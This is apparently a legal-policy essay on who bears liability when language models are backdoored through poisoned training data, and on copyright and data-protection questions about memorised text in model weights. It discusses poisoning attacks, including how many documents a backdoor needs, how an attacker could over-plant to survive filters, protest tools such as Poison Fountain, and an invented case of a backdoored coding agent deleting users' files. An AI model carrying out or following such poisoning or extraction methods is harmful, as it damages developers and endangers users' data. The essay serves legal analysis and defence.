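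Deployers know the least about how a model was trained but the most about how it is used, and they decide whether it can run commands, send money or advise patients. Requiring an agent to ask before deleting files prevents the same harm whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary mistake, so deployers have reason to require this even if they know nothing about poisoning.

The Coalition for Secure AI divides these duties between "providers" and "consumers". Providers include developers of base models and agents, and companies that host models. The coalition makes them responsible for the model's basic robustness, safety training, server security and standard guardrails. Consumers are application developers and the organisations that use the systems. They manage prompts and context, filter within their applications, monitor compliance and detect incidents.

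This division works fairly well for an attack through the prompt, but poorly for one through pre-training data. Neither list mentions where training data comes from, and the division leaves out curators and site owners. It also makes consumers responsible for detecting incidents, though they may see a strange output but can't search the corpus or examine checkpoints. A better division would have consumers report suspicious behaviour and providers investigate it and reply by a deadline.

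### Whether a foreseeable attack makes the developer negligent

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, was less careful than a reasonable person in its position, and thereby caused harm that the law compensates. Published attacks seem to help such a claim, because a developer training a model now can hardly say it could not have imagined one. Researchers warned in 2023 that outsiders could poison web-scale datasets, and in 2025 they showed how few documents a simple backdoor needs. In December 2026, Anand explained the finding to business readers in *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*.

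Developers can reply that no known filter would have caught the documents. Anand's article also supports this side, since it says a few hundred files can easily evade detection in such large and varied training data. Knowing about the risk of poisoning doesn't make a developer careless for not using a filter that wasn't available.

An imperfect filter can still stop an attack, so the reply only answers a claim that the developer's filter should have been perfect. If a filter had removed 150 of 250 poisoned documents, the remaining 100 would have been too few to create the gibberish backdoor in Souly and colleagues' tests. An attacker who expected such a filter could plant 625 documents so that 250 survived, although posting more might make the campaign easier to notice. The developer could also have left out comment sections, held back text that suddenly appeared on many sites, or tested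 its agent for commands that nobody requested.

Whether a court would expect these precautions depends on what they cost and how much harm they prevent. The American judge Learned Hand put this as a formula in 1947. Adapted to a precaution that lowers the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, it makes a defendant negligent for leaving the precaution out if

B < (P₀ − P₁) · L

where B is the cost of the precaution and L is the size of the loss. Suppose leaving out comments would cost a developer $2 million, and a successful backdoor would cause $200 million of harm. If the precaution cuts the probability from 2% to 0.5%, it prevents $3 million of expected harm, and leaving it out is negligent. If it cuts the probability only to 1.5%, it prevents $1 million, and a reasonable developer could do without it. Nobody appears to have measured these probabilities for a commercial corpus, so a court would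 have to rely on experts' guesses.

A developer would not necessarily avoid liability by showing that its competitors took no precautions either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Hand's court held tug owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though many owners did not supply them. Working radios were available at the time, and a claimant in a poisoning case would likewise have to name a precaution that was available when the developer trained the model and show that it would probably have prevented the harm.

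The developer might also argue that the poisoner's deliberate act breaks the chain of causation. Courts often accept this argument when a stranger commits a crime that nobody had reason to expect, but are less likely to when the crime is the danger the defendant should have guarded against. Published attacks help a claimant most on this point because they make it hard to call the poisoner's act unexpected, though they don't show what the developer should have done about it. The negligence argument is therefore strong against a developer that ignored easy precautions, but weak against one that took them and still missed the poison.

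### Criminal law and contracts

Whether the poisoner committed a crime depends mostly on how the text reached the corpus. Breaking into a developer's storage to change files is an offence almost everywhere. Posting poisoned comments is harder to classify, because the site allows posting and the developer's own crawler collects the text. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers anyone who knowingly causes the transmission of information and thereby intentionally damages a protected computer without authorisation. Damage includes impairing the integrity of a program, and a backdoor arguably does that. Section 3 of Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers unauthorised acts by anyone who intends to impair a program or the reliability of data, or who is reckless about doing so.

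In the 2006 English case *DPP v Lennon*, a teenager had flooded his former employer with emails, and the court held that a company with an email system consents to receive ordinary messages but not messages sent to disrupt it. A prosecutor could argue by analogy that a developer that runs a crawler consents to receive ordinary pages but not text written to damage its model. The defence could answer that Lennon sent his emails to the company, whereas the poisoner posted text on a website and the developer collected it. No court appears to have decided the point. Prosecution is much easier if the poisoner later uses the resulting backdoor to run commands on someone else's computer.

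A conviction would rarely compensate anyone, and businesses mostly divide such losses by contract. Developers commonly disclaim warranties and cap their liability at the fees a customer has paid. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. A deployer with enough bargaining power should ask the developer to keep records of the corpus, preserve each model version, report known faults and cooperate with investigations. These promises are more useful than a guarantee that the data contain no poison, because no developer could verify that.

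### The EU AI Act on data poisoning

The AI Act mentions data poisoning by name, but only for high-risk systems. Article 15, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data. The European Commission's *Article 15* summary adds that solutions should suit the system's risks and context. A provider could therefore argue that some measures were not appropriate for its system.

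According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, these duties will begin on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. They fall on the provider of the high-risk system, which may not have trained the model. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's language model will have to deal with poisoning in a corpus it has never seen. Article 25 requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs, so the provider should ask for the developer's data records when negotiating that agreement.

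The EU AI Act's wording on poisoning covers attacks, while a separate part of Article 15 deals with errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that problems in training data can change a model's output in unwanted ways whether or not an attacker caused them. A provider may not know whether a fault was planted, and so may not know which part of the article applies. One procedure that satisfies both parts would be safer.

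Article 55, which already applies to the largest general-purpose models, requires providers to manage systemic risks and ensure adequate cybersecurity, but doesn't name data poisoning. The Act also doesn't give injured people a right to compensation.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people harmed by a defective product claim compensation without proving that anyone was careless. Following a correction published in May 2026, it applies to products that companies first supply in the EU after December 8, 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. Member states have until December 9 to pass national laws, which matter because a directive alone doesn't bind private parties in disputes with each other. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on December 4 that Austria's government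 had not yet put a bill before parliament.

| Rule | Effect when a model is poisoned |
|---|---|
| Only individuals can claim, for death, injury, damaged property or lost non-professional data | A business can't claim, and nobody can claim for a purely financial loss or a breach of privacy alone |
| A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once a claim is plausible | The developer may have to produce corpus records and test results, with protection for trade secrets |
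| A court presumes a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence or the product obviously malfunctions | Refusing to disclose the records can lose the developer the case |
| A court presumes a defect or its causal role if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows it is likely | The claimant doesn't have to trace the poisoned documents |
| A third party's act doesn't reduce liability | The developer can't pay less because a poisoner was involved |
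| A contract can't exclude liability to the injured person | The small print protects the developer only against other businesses |
| Claims expire after three years from discovery and normally ten years from release | A backdoor that stays hidden for eleven years may leave no claim |

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. The disclosure duty also applies only between claimant and defendant, so it doesn't help an investigator get logs from a website owner.

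It is less clear whether false advice counts as a defect. The recitals in the *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) treat AI software as a product even when customers use it over the internet, but exclude information, such as the content of an e-book. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that an Austrian newspaper was not a defective product merely because it printed harmful health advice. A chatbot's developer could rely on that ruling if its poisoned model gave similar advice. Software that generates dangerous answers should probably be treated as unsafe itself, since the recitals hold manufacturers liable for unexpected behaviour that their products develop. But until a court decides, a backdoor that makes an agent delete files is a much safer basis for a claim. The exclusion of information also makes it doubtful that a curator's corpus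 is a product.

A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge available anywhere. This differs from the negligence argument about filters, because a developer that shows no filter would have caught the documents could still lose if a test of the finished model could have found the backdoor. The defence would be weak for a backdoor with one fixed output, which published scanners often detect, and stronger for one planted in pre-training and triggered by ordinary file paths. Under the recitals, the defect must have been undiscoverable for the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, so a developer that still hosts a model after someone publishes a way to find its backdoor would probably lose the defence. Member states can also remove the defence for certain kinds of product.

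Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, counts as its manufacturer. This could include a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model. The company avoids liability if it proves that the defect relates to a part it didn't affect, but that is hard to show because fine-tuning can change weights throughout a model. Smaller changes that don't alter the product's purpose or risks would not make the company a manufacturer.

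The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds a commercial product on such software can be liable for the software's defects, but the people who wrote it are not. The directive does apply if the supplier charges a price, or asks for personal data in return and uses the data for anything other than improving the software's security or compatibility. The recitals describe open-source software as having openly shared source code that anyone can use and modify. It is unclear whether a model with public weights and a secret corpus qualifies.

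Businesses with financial losses still have to rely on contract or negligence. The European Commission proposed rules in 2022 that would have made it easier to prove fault in claims over AI, but withdrew them in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October for a new liability law, while Arba Kokalari of the centre-right argued that the AI Act was already a full rulebook. But the Act doesn't provide compensation. In Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, the politician Brando Benifei discusses the gaps the withdrawal left and how hard it is to assign responsibility when many companies contribute to one system.

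### Poisoning as protest or self-defence

Some people poison data openly because they object to AI or to the way companies collect their work. Poison Fountain, which launched in January 2026, gives website owners links to hide in their pages. The links lead crawlers to a nearly endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the project's stated aim "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", which it describes as a threat to the human species. An unnamed insider told *The Register* that the project's members work for major US AI companies and that regulation can't stop a technology that has already spread worldwide.

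Nightshade is a tool that lets artists alter their own pictures in ways people hardly notice but an image generator learns from. A University of Chicago team led by Shawn Shan, who also led the work on *Poison Forensics*, released it in January 2024. A model trained on enough altered pictures of dogs may start drawing cats when a user asks for a dog. The team says it wants to make training on unlicensed images expensive enough that developers prefer to pay for a licence.

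The case for such tools is that artists and website owners have few other defences. Lawsuits are slow and costly, and crawler operators can ignore requests to stay away. The poison also sits on the owner's own pages, so a developer can avoid it by asking permission or leaving those pages alone. This argument supports Nightshade better than Poison Fountain, because an artist who alters her own pictures is protecting them, whereas Poison Fountain supplies material made by others in order to damage AI in general.

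The main objection is that the harm may fall on the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* (2026) describes a "huge risk of collateral damage". A programmer who has never copied anyone's work may receive faulty code, and a patient may be harmed if a hospital runs it. Researchers and non-profit archives that collect the same pages will also collect the poison. The person who posts it can't limit where it goes or withdraw it once a model has trained on it.

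Poison Fountain may also be least effective against its intended targets. Its buggy code has no rare trigger, so it has to compete with large amounts of working code. If Halder and colleagues' simplified model is a good guide, the project would do most of its damage in obscure programming languages, where working examples are scarce, and would hardly affect common ones. Nobody appears to have measured its effect on a real model.

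Website owners have milder options than spreading dangerous errors, and these are much easier to defend. *AI Data Poisoning* (Schneier, 2025) describes a Cloudflare feature that wastes unauthorised crawlers' computing resources by leading them into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages. An owner who wants proof of copying can use a random data mark. A protester who spreads dangerous errors also takes a legal risk, because a public statement of intent to cause damage gives prosecutors evidence that is usually hard to find.

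### An invented incident

Suppose someone the police never identify posts comments on thousands of programming blogs, and enough of them reach a training corpus to plant a backdoor. A Dutch developer applies ordinary filters to the corpus, trains a model on it, and licenses the model to a Spanish company. In February 2027 that company launches a coding assistant under its own brand and lets it run commands without the user's approval. The assistant deletes the user's files whenever a file path contains a certain name. A hobbyist loses her family photographs and pays €900 to recover them. A design firm loses client files worth €400,000, but its contract with the Spanish company caps that company's liability at a year's fees, or €12,000.

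The poisoner caused the fault and deserves most of the blame, but pays nothing. The developer had the best chance to keep the poisoned comments out of the training data, and the Spanish company had the best chance to stop the deletions. The hobbyist can claim her €900 from the Spanish company if the new directive is part of her national law. She doesn't have to prove poisoning, because an assistant that deletes personal files without asking is unsafe whatever the reason. She can also claim from the developer, but then she has to show that the model itself was defective, relying on the presumptions if necessary. The developer could try to prove that the backdoor was undiscoverable, but the Spanish company could hardly argue that the missing confirmation step was.

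The design firm can't use the directive because it is a business. It will probably recover €12,000 under its contract, unless national law sets the cap aside, for example because the Spanish company was grossly negligent. A negligence claim against the developer would require evidence that a reasonable precaution would have kept enough of the comments out.

Now suppose the developer is a university that published the model as free, open-source software outside any commercial activity, and everything else stays the same.

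| Question | The developer sells the model | A university gives it away |
|---|---|---|
| Who caused the fault? | The poisoner, with the developer and the Spanish company contributing | The same, with the university in the developer's place |
| Whose job was prevention? | The developer for the data, the Spanish company for permissions | The Spanish company takes on more of the testing, because it chose a model that came with no promises |
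| Who pays the hobbyist? | The Spanish company or the developer | The Spanish company |
| Can the Spanish company recover its payment? | Possibly, from the developer | Not from the university under the directive |
| Who deserves blame? | Mostly the poisoner, and the Spanish company for the missing confirmation step | The same |

The university could still face a negligence claim, because the directive leaves national fault rules in place. But the hobbyist would have to prove that the university was careless, and few people would bring that case to recover €900.

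## Who answers for memorised text

When a model reproduces a novel or a song, there is usually no attacker to blame. Courts then have to decide whether the model's weights contain a copy of the work in the legal sense. They also have to decide whether the user or the company that runs the model makes the copy when a prompt produces the text.

The first question has larger consequences. If only the output is a copy, a developer can comply by blocking it. If the weights are also a copy, the developer may infringe even if nobody asks for the text, and everyone who downloads the model makes another copy. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) notes that courts paid little attention to this question before November 2025. That month, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart and appear to have given opposite answers.

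### GEMA against OpenAI

GEMA collects licence fees for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany. It sued OpenAI in Munich over nine German song lyrics that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. According to PwC's *LG München*, the Munich Regional Court compared the lyrics in the training data with the chatbot's answers and found the lyrics too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the lyrics were embodied in the model's parameters and that this counted as a copy, even though the parameters hold only probabilities.

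OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception, an EU rule that lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The court distinguished three phases, which TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* describes as preparing the corpus, analysing it in training, and answering prompts. The court placed memorisation in the second phase and held that the exception does not cover it. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025) reads the judgment as still allowing training that doesn't lead to memorisation. On that reading, whether training was lawful depends partly on whether the model memorised the works, which the developer can't fully predict.

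OpenAI also argued that users were responsible for what their prompts produced. According to Thyagarajan's *ChatGPT output of song lyrics infringes copyright*, the court disagreed because simple prompts don't transfer liability to the user. A user who asks for the words of a song contributes almost nothing to the output. Liability might be different for a user who pasted in half the song and spent hours working around a filter.

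On November 11, 2025, the Munich Regional Court ordered OpenAI to stop the infringement, disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and pay damages. It rejected only a claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. In Conventus Law's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court GEMA v OpenAI*, lawyers at Bird & Bird suggest that providers may need filters, licences or retraining. A filter would deal only with the outputs, so if the weights are themselves an infringing copy, OpenAI would need a licence or a different model.

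OpenAI's appeal was still pending in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). The appeal court may examine the first question more closely. In *Memorization of Copyrighted Works by AI Models Under EU Law*, Okoń questions whether EU law should count a probabilistic encoding as a reproduction when nobody can perceive it directly.

### GEMA against Suno

The same chamber went further on July 31, 2026, in a case involving Suno, an American company that sells a program that generates songs. Suno had trained two versions of its model on six well-known works, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* explains that Suno took the recordings from YouTube by bypassing a technical measure that prevents downloads.

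Each of GEMA's prompts contained a song's title, its lyrics and a style instruction, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm. GEMA entered each prompt between four and 176 times. Suno argued that these narrow prompts had caused the similarities and that its model's weights held only patterns. The court rejected both arguments. It ruled out coincidence because the musical matches were long and complex, and held that repeating a prompt does not steer the output.

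The court was right that repetition alone can't put a melody into a model. But lyrics constrain a tune, because their stresses and line lengths suggest a rhythm. GEMA could have strengthened the evidence with a negative control, by giving Suno the lyrics of songs released after the model's training ended and measuring how closely the generated tunes resembled the real ones.

As in the earlier case, the court held that the mining exception covers the preparation of training material but not the lasting copy in the weights. It compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still contain the picture or song, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The exception also requires lawful access, and Suno had bypassed YouTube's protection. The court also held Suno responsible for the outputs, because the company had chosen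 the data, trained the models and caused the memorisation.

Suno must stop using the six songs, disclose the scale of its use and pay damages that the court has yet to set. The order covers storing the songs as parameters, and PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty* reports a penalty for each breach. The order also covers training in the United States, to which the court applied American law. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can use the rule that let the court judge acts abroad. A novelist would presumably have to rely on copies or outputs in Germany. The judgment is not final, and in early September 2026 Suno could still appeal.

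### Getty Images against Stability AI

The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, and dropped its claim about outputs after Stability blocked the prompts that had produced them. This left a narrower claim that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the model available there.

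On November 4, 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith held that something intangible, such as a set of weights, can be an infringing copy under English law. She found that Stable Diffusion was not one, because it had never stored or reproduced Getty's photographs. She dismissed Getty's copyright claim but upheld a limited trade mark claim over imitations of its watermark in some generated images.

The Freelance describes the Suno judgment as directly contradicting the Getty judgment. The two courts describe models very differently, but they had different evidence. Getty argued that the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have involved infringement. It did not argue that they contained its photographs. An English court with evidence of a model reproducing a novel could therefore reach a different result without overruling Smith. Lemley and Cooper similarly note that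 the Getty case involved a different model, a different medium and different evidence.

In December 2025, Smith gave Getty permission to appeal her decision. Lemley and Cooper still treat that decision as the position in English law, in an article that cites sources they checked in late August 2026.

### The EU Court of Justice

A ruling from the EU Court of Justice would bind the German courts, but the Court has not yet issued one. Its first case on generative AI, *Like Company v Google*, comes from Hungary, where a publisher complains that Google's Gemini chatbot used its news articles. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar published his opinion, which proposes a solution to the judges but doesn't bind them. The judges have only begun their deliberations.

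The case may not settle the question about weights. Szpunar wants the judges to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, because nothing shows that Google trained on the publisher's articles (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He adds that the mining exception generally allows training. Cornelißen notes in *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) that developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites, a limit that would matter for many book collections. Szpunar also discusses the trained model itself, but warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

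His main advice concerns retrieval, where he would protect a retrieved article's wording but not its facts. An answer could infringe if it recognisably reused so much of the wording that the reader no longer needed the original. The chatbot's provider would be responsible if such use was inherent in its business model, or if the provider had failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

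If courts applied the same test to memorised text, a developer with a working filter would be in a much better position than one without. Under the Munich approach, by contrast, the weights infringe however good the filter is.

### Why the American authors lost on the evidence they had

American courts have mostly considered whether training is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Evidence that a model reproduces a book's text can affect several of these factors, but the authors who sued in the two best-known cases, both decided in June 2025, had little or none.

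In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup assumed that Anthropic's models had kept compressed copies of the books they trained on. But the three authors who sued did not allege that Claude had ever given an infringing passage to a user, and Anthropic used software to prevent this. Alsup held that the training was fair use and said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case. He did not extend this protection to the pirated books Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company settled those claims for $1.5 billion.

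In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the authors argued that Llama could recite their books, but the evidence showed that even prompts designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 tokens from any book. Judge Vince Chhabria decided that so little text could not replace a book. He ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had not shown that the model harmed their market, and he stressed that another group with better evidence might win.

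Such evidence may have existed. Cooper and colleagues later found that Llama 3.1 70B had partly memorised *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, one of the plaintiffs. That finding doesn't show that Llama could replace the book, because the model may assign much of the text too low a probability for anyone to extract it.

The Munich court rejected Suno's fair use defence. It said the case differed from those in the American rulings because Suno's model could generate music substantially similar to the originals.

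### The New York Times against OpenAI

The New York Times began with much stronger evidence of extraction. Its December 2023 complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages from its articles. OpenAI replied in February 2024 that the Times had paid someone to "hack" OpenAI's products. It said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts, had included parts of the articles in its prompts, and had broken the terms of use. The Times said it had simply prompted the model with the openings of its own articles to find out whether OpenAI had copied them.

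OpenAI's argument does little to show that the weights don't contain the articles. Even if the Times made 20,000 attempts to get its 100 examples, one success in 200 would be far too many to explain by guessing, because the model produced hundreds of consecutive words that were not in the prompt. The argument is stronger on harm, because readers are unlikely to try hundreds of times to get an article they could read elsewhere. It is also relevant to who made the copy, since someone who works hard to extract a text contributes more to the result than someone who asks an ordinary question.

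Judge Sidney Stein allowed the main copyright claims to proceed in April 2025. In a related case that October, he declined to dismiss authors' claims that some of ChatGPT's outputs were too similar to their books, even without word-for-word copying. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. These could show how often ordinary users receive memorised text, which Lemley and Cooper say researchers have rarely studied. The suits were still pending in November 2026, according to the writers' organisation Authors Alliance.

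| Case | Evidence of memorised works | Are the weights a copy? | Who answers for the outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA v OpenAI | Nine lyrics from simple prompts | Yes, under appeal | OpenAI |
| GEMA v Suno | Six songs, 4–176 attempts each | Yes, not final | Suno |
| Getty v Stability AI | None that the weights contained photographs | No | Getty dropped the claim |
| Bartz v. Anthropic | The judge assumed it | Not decided, but training was fair use | No infringing output alleged |
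| Kadrey v. Meta | About 50 tokens at most | Not decided | No substantial output shown |
| New York Times v. OpenAI | 100 examples | Not decided | Not decided |

### When a passage appears only sometimes

A model may produce a memorised passage on one attempt and something else on the next, whereas a book on a hard disk opens the same way every time. Lemley and Cooper ask whether that counts as a copy under American law. Lemley, a law professor, previously represented Meta in *Kadrey* and Anthropic in *Bartz*, and said he had no clients as of July 2026. Cooper is the computer scientist behind many of the extraction studies described earlier.

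The US Copyright Act defines a copy as an object in which a work is "fixed", meaning stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a moment. The definition is badly drafted because, read literally, it requires the author's permission for a work to be fixed, so no unauthorised copy could count. Courts ignore this problem, but Lemley and Cooper conclude that the wording alone can't settle whether a model is a copy.

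They compare models with more familiar technologies. A compressed photograph loses detail but looks the same each time someone opens it, so it is a copy. Microsoft Word can produce every *Harry Potter* novel, but only if someone types the words in, so it contains none of them. The important difference is how much information the user has to supply to get the work. They expect courts to hold that a model contains a copy of a work only if someone can extract it with relatively little effort.

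Consider two passages of 50 tokens. Given the preceding text, the model produces the first with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.001. A user would normally get the first passage on the first attempt, but would need 1,000 attempts, on average, to get the second. The gap is much wider for longer extracts. If ten such passages follow one another, and each has the same probability once the model has written the ones before it, the chances of getting all ten in a single attempt are

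0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60 and 0.001¹⁰ = 10⁻³⁰

The first text counts as a copy under Lemley and Cooper's test. Their real example is Llama 3.1 70B's copy of the first *Harry Potter* novel, a 99.2% match with the original. They also write that every passage in the book has a probability above 95%. That conflicts with their earlier measurements, in which only 43.3% of the text fell within passages with a probability of at least 50%. The example still holds because the team did generate the whole book.

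The second text is harder to classify. One argument against calling it a copy is that a model gives some probability to an enormous number of possible texts. If the one matching output in 1,000 were stored in the model, the 999 others would be stored there too, and the model would contain more texts than there are atoms in the universe. Lemley and Cooper also give the reply that each of the other outputs might have a probability of only one in 100 million, which would make the memorised passage 100,000 times likelier than any of them. They tentatively conclude that a work is probably not a copy if it takes thousands of attempts to extract.

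The reply seems stronger as an account of what is in the weights, because training has clearly singled out one text. But the legal test is whether the work is stable enough to be reproduced, and a developer could reasonably argue that a work reproduced only once in 1,000 attempts does not meet it.

A more serious difficulty is that the effort needed to extract a passage depends on the software used. Someone who has downloaded the weights can use beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of choosing tokens at random. If the second passage is likelier than every alternative, beam search may produce it on the first attempt. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the answer can change as extraction methods improve. A developer could therefore release a model that does not contain a copy of a book in the legal sense, and later find that it does because somebody has published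 a better search method.

The Munich court appears to accept more effort in extracting a text than Lemley and Cooper would. If only one of 176 identical prompts had produced a matching song, the success rate would have been about 0.6%, well within the range they find difficult. At the other extreme, they see no copy of Richard Kadrey's *Sandman Slim* in Llama in any meaningful legal sense, at least on the evidence current methods can provide.

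Even if a model contains a copy, the developer may not be liable. American courts disregard trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest the courts could extend this rule to text that users can't realistically extract. A court might also find the copy in the weights to be fair use, for much the same reasons as training. Without such a defence, companies that publish their weights would be worse off than companies that keep them private, because every download would be another infringing copy. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy. They would prefer the law to consider only what a model outputs.

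### What the EU code asks of developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, already focuses on outputs. Developers that sign its copyright chapter promise proportionate technical safeguards to stop their models from reproducing protected training content in an infringing way. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms or, for open-source models, to warn against them in the documentation. Both promises apply whether the developer runs the model in its own product or supplies it to another company.

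Signatories also agree that, when they crawl the web for training data, they will not bypass paywalls or similar protections, will avoid known piracy sites, and will respect instructions not to crawl a site. They must give rights holders a contact point for complaints, so an author who has extracted her novel from a model knows where to send the evidence.

Following the code doesn't make a model lawful. Morrison Foerster quotes the code's statement that adherence "does not constitute compliance with Union law on copyright and related rights", which the court cited against Suno. On the Munich court's view, a developer could block every infringing output, meet all its commitments under the code, and still infringe copyright through the model's weights.

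### Personal data in the weights

Copyright protects an author's expression, so it doesn't help a person whose home address a model has memorised. Data protection law does help, and it applies even to a single line of text. But it raises a version of the first question, which is whether the weights contain personal data or the model only produces it when prompted.

Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that storing a language model does not count as processing personal data, because the model stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, none of which relates to an identifiable person. On this view, people could demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself.

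In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, adopted an opinion that rejects any general rule that models trained on personal data are anonymous. Under the opinion, such a model is anonymous only if the probability that someone could extract the data directly from it and the probability that someone could obtain them through prompts, even by accident, are both insignificant. Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The developer needs documents and test results to support a claim that its model is anonymous.

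The board's position fits the technical evidence better. The argument about fragments would apply equally to a novel that a model can recite in full. Hamburg may still be right about most people in practice, because a model is unlikely to memorise an address that appeared once in its corpus. But that is a reason to test the model, which the board's approach requires.

The board's threshold is also much stricter than Lemley and Cooper's. Under their test, a passage that appears once in 1,000 attempts is probably not a copy. But if the passage is a woman's new address and a violent former partner is looking for her, one in 1,000 is not insignificant, because a simple program can make 3,000 attempts in an afternoon. A regulator would have to consider whether someone like him could supply the right prompt and recognise the true address among false ones.

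Under Article 17 of the GDPR, a person can demand that a company erase their personal data on several grounds, including that the company processed it unlawfully. The company normally has a month to respond. The right has exceptions, for example where erasure would conflict with freedom of expression. If the demand is valid, the developer should at least remove the data from its stored corpus, so that the next model doesn't learn it, and stop the current model from producing it.

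On Hamburg's view, that would be enough. But if the weights contain personal data, a filter only hides the data, and the duty to erase extends to the model. Unlearning may not satisfy that duty, because current methods often leave the information recoverable. According to the board's opinion, regulators can order a developer to delete part of a dataset, all of it or even the model, if that is proportionate. Deleting a model over one address would rarely be proportionate. A regulator could more reasonably require a filter now, proof that it withstands repeated and varied prompts, and a date by which a model trained without the address will replace the old one.

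To filter an address out of a chatbot's answers, the developer has to keep some record of it, which creates another piece of personal data to protect. Storing a keyed hash is safer than storing the address, but it catches only the exact wording, and a model may write "Street" in one answer and "St" in the next. Blocking the person's name would be simpler, but it would also stop the chatbot from discussing anyone else with that name.
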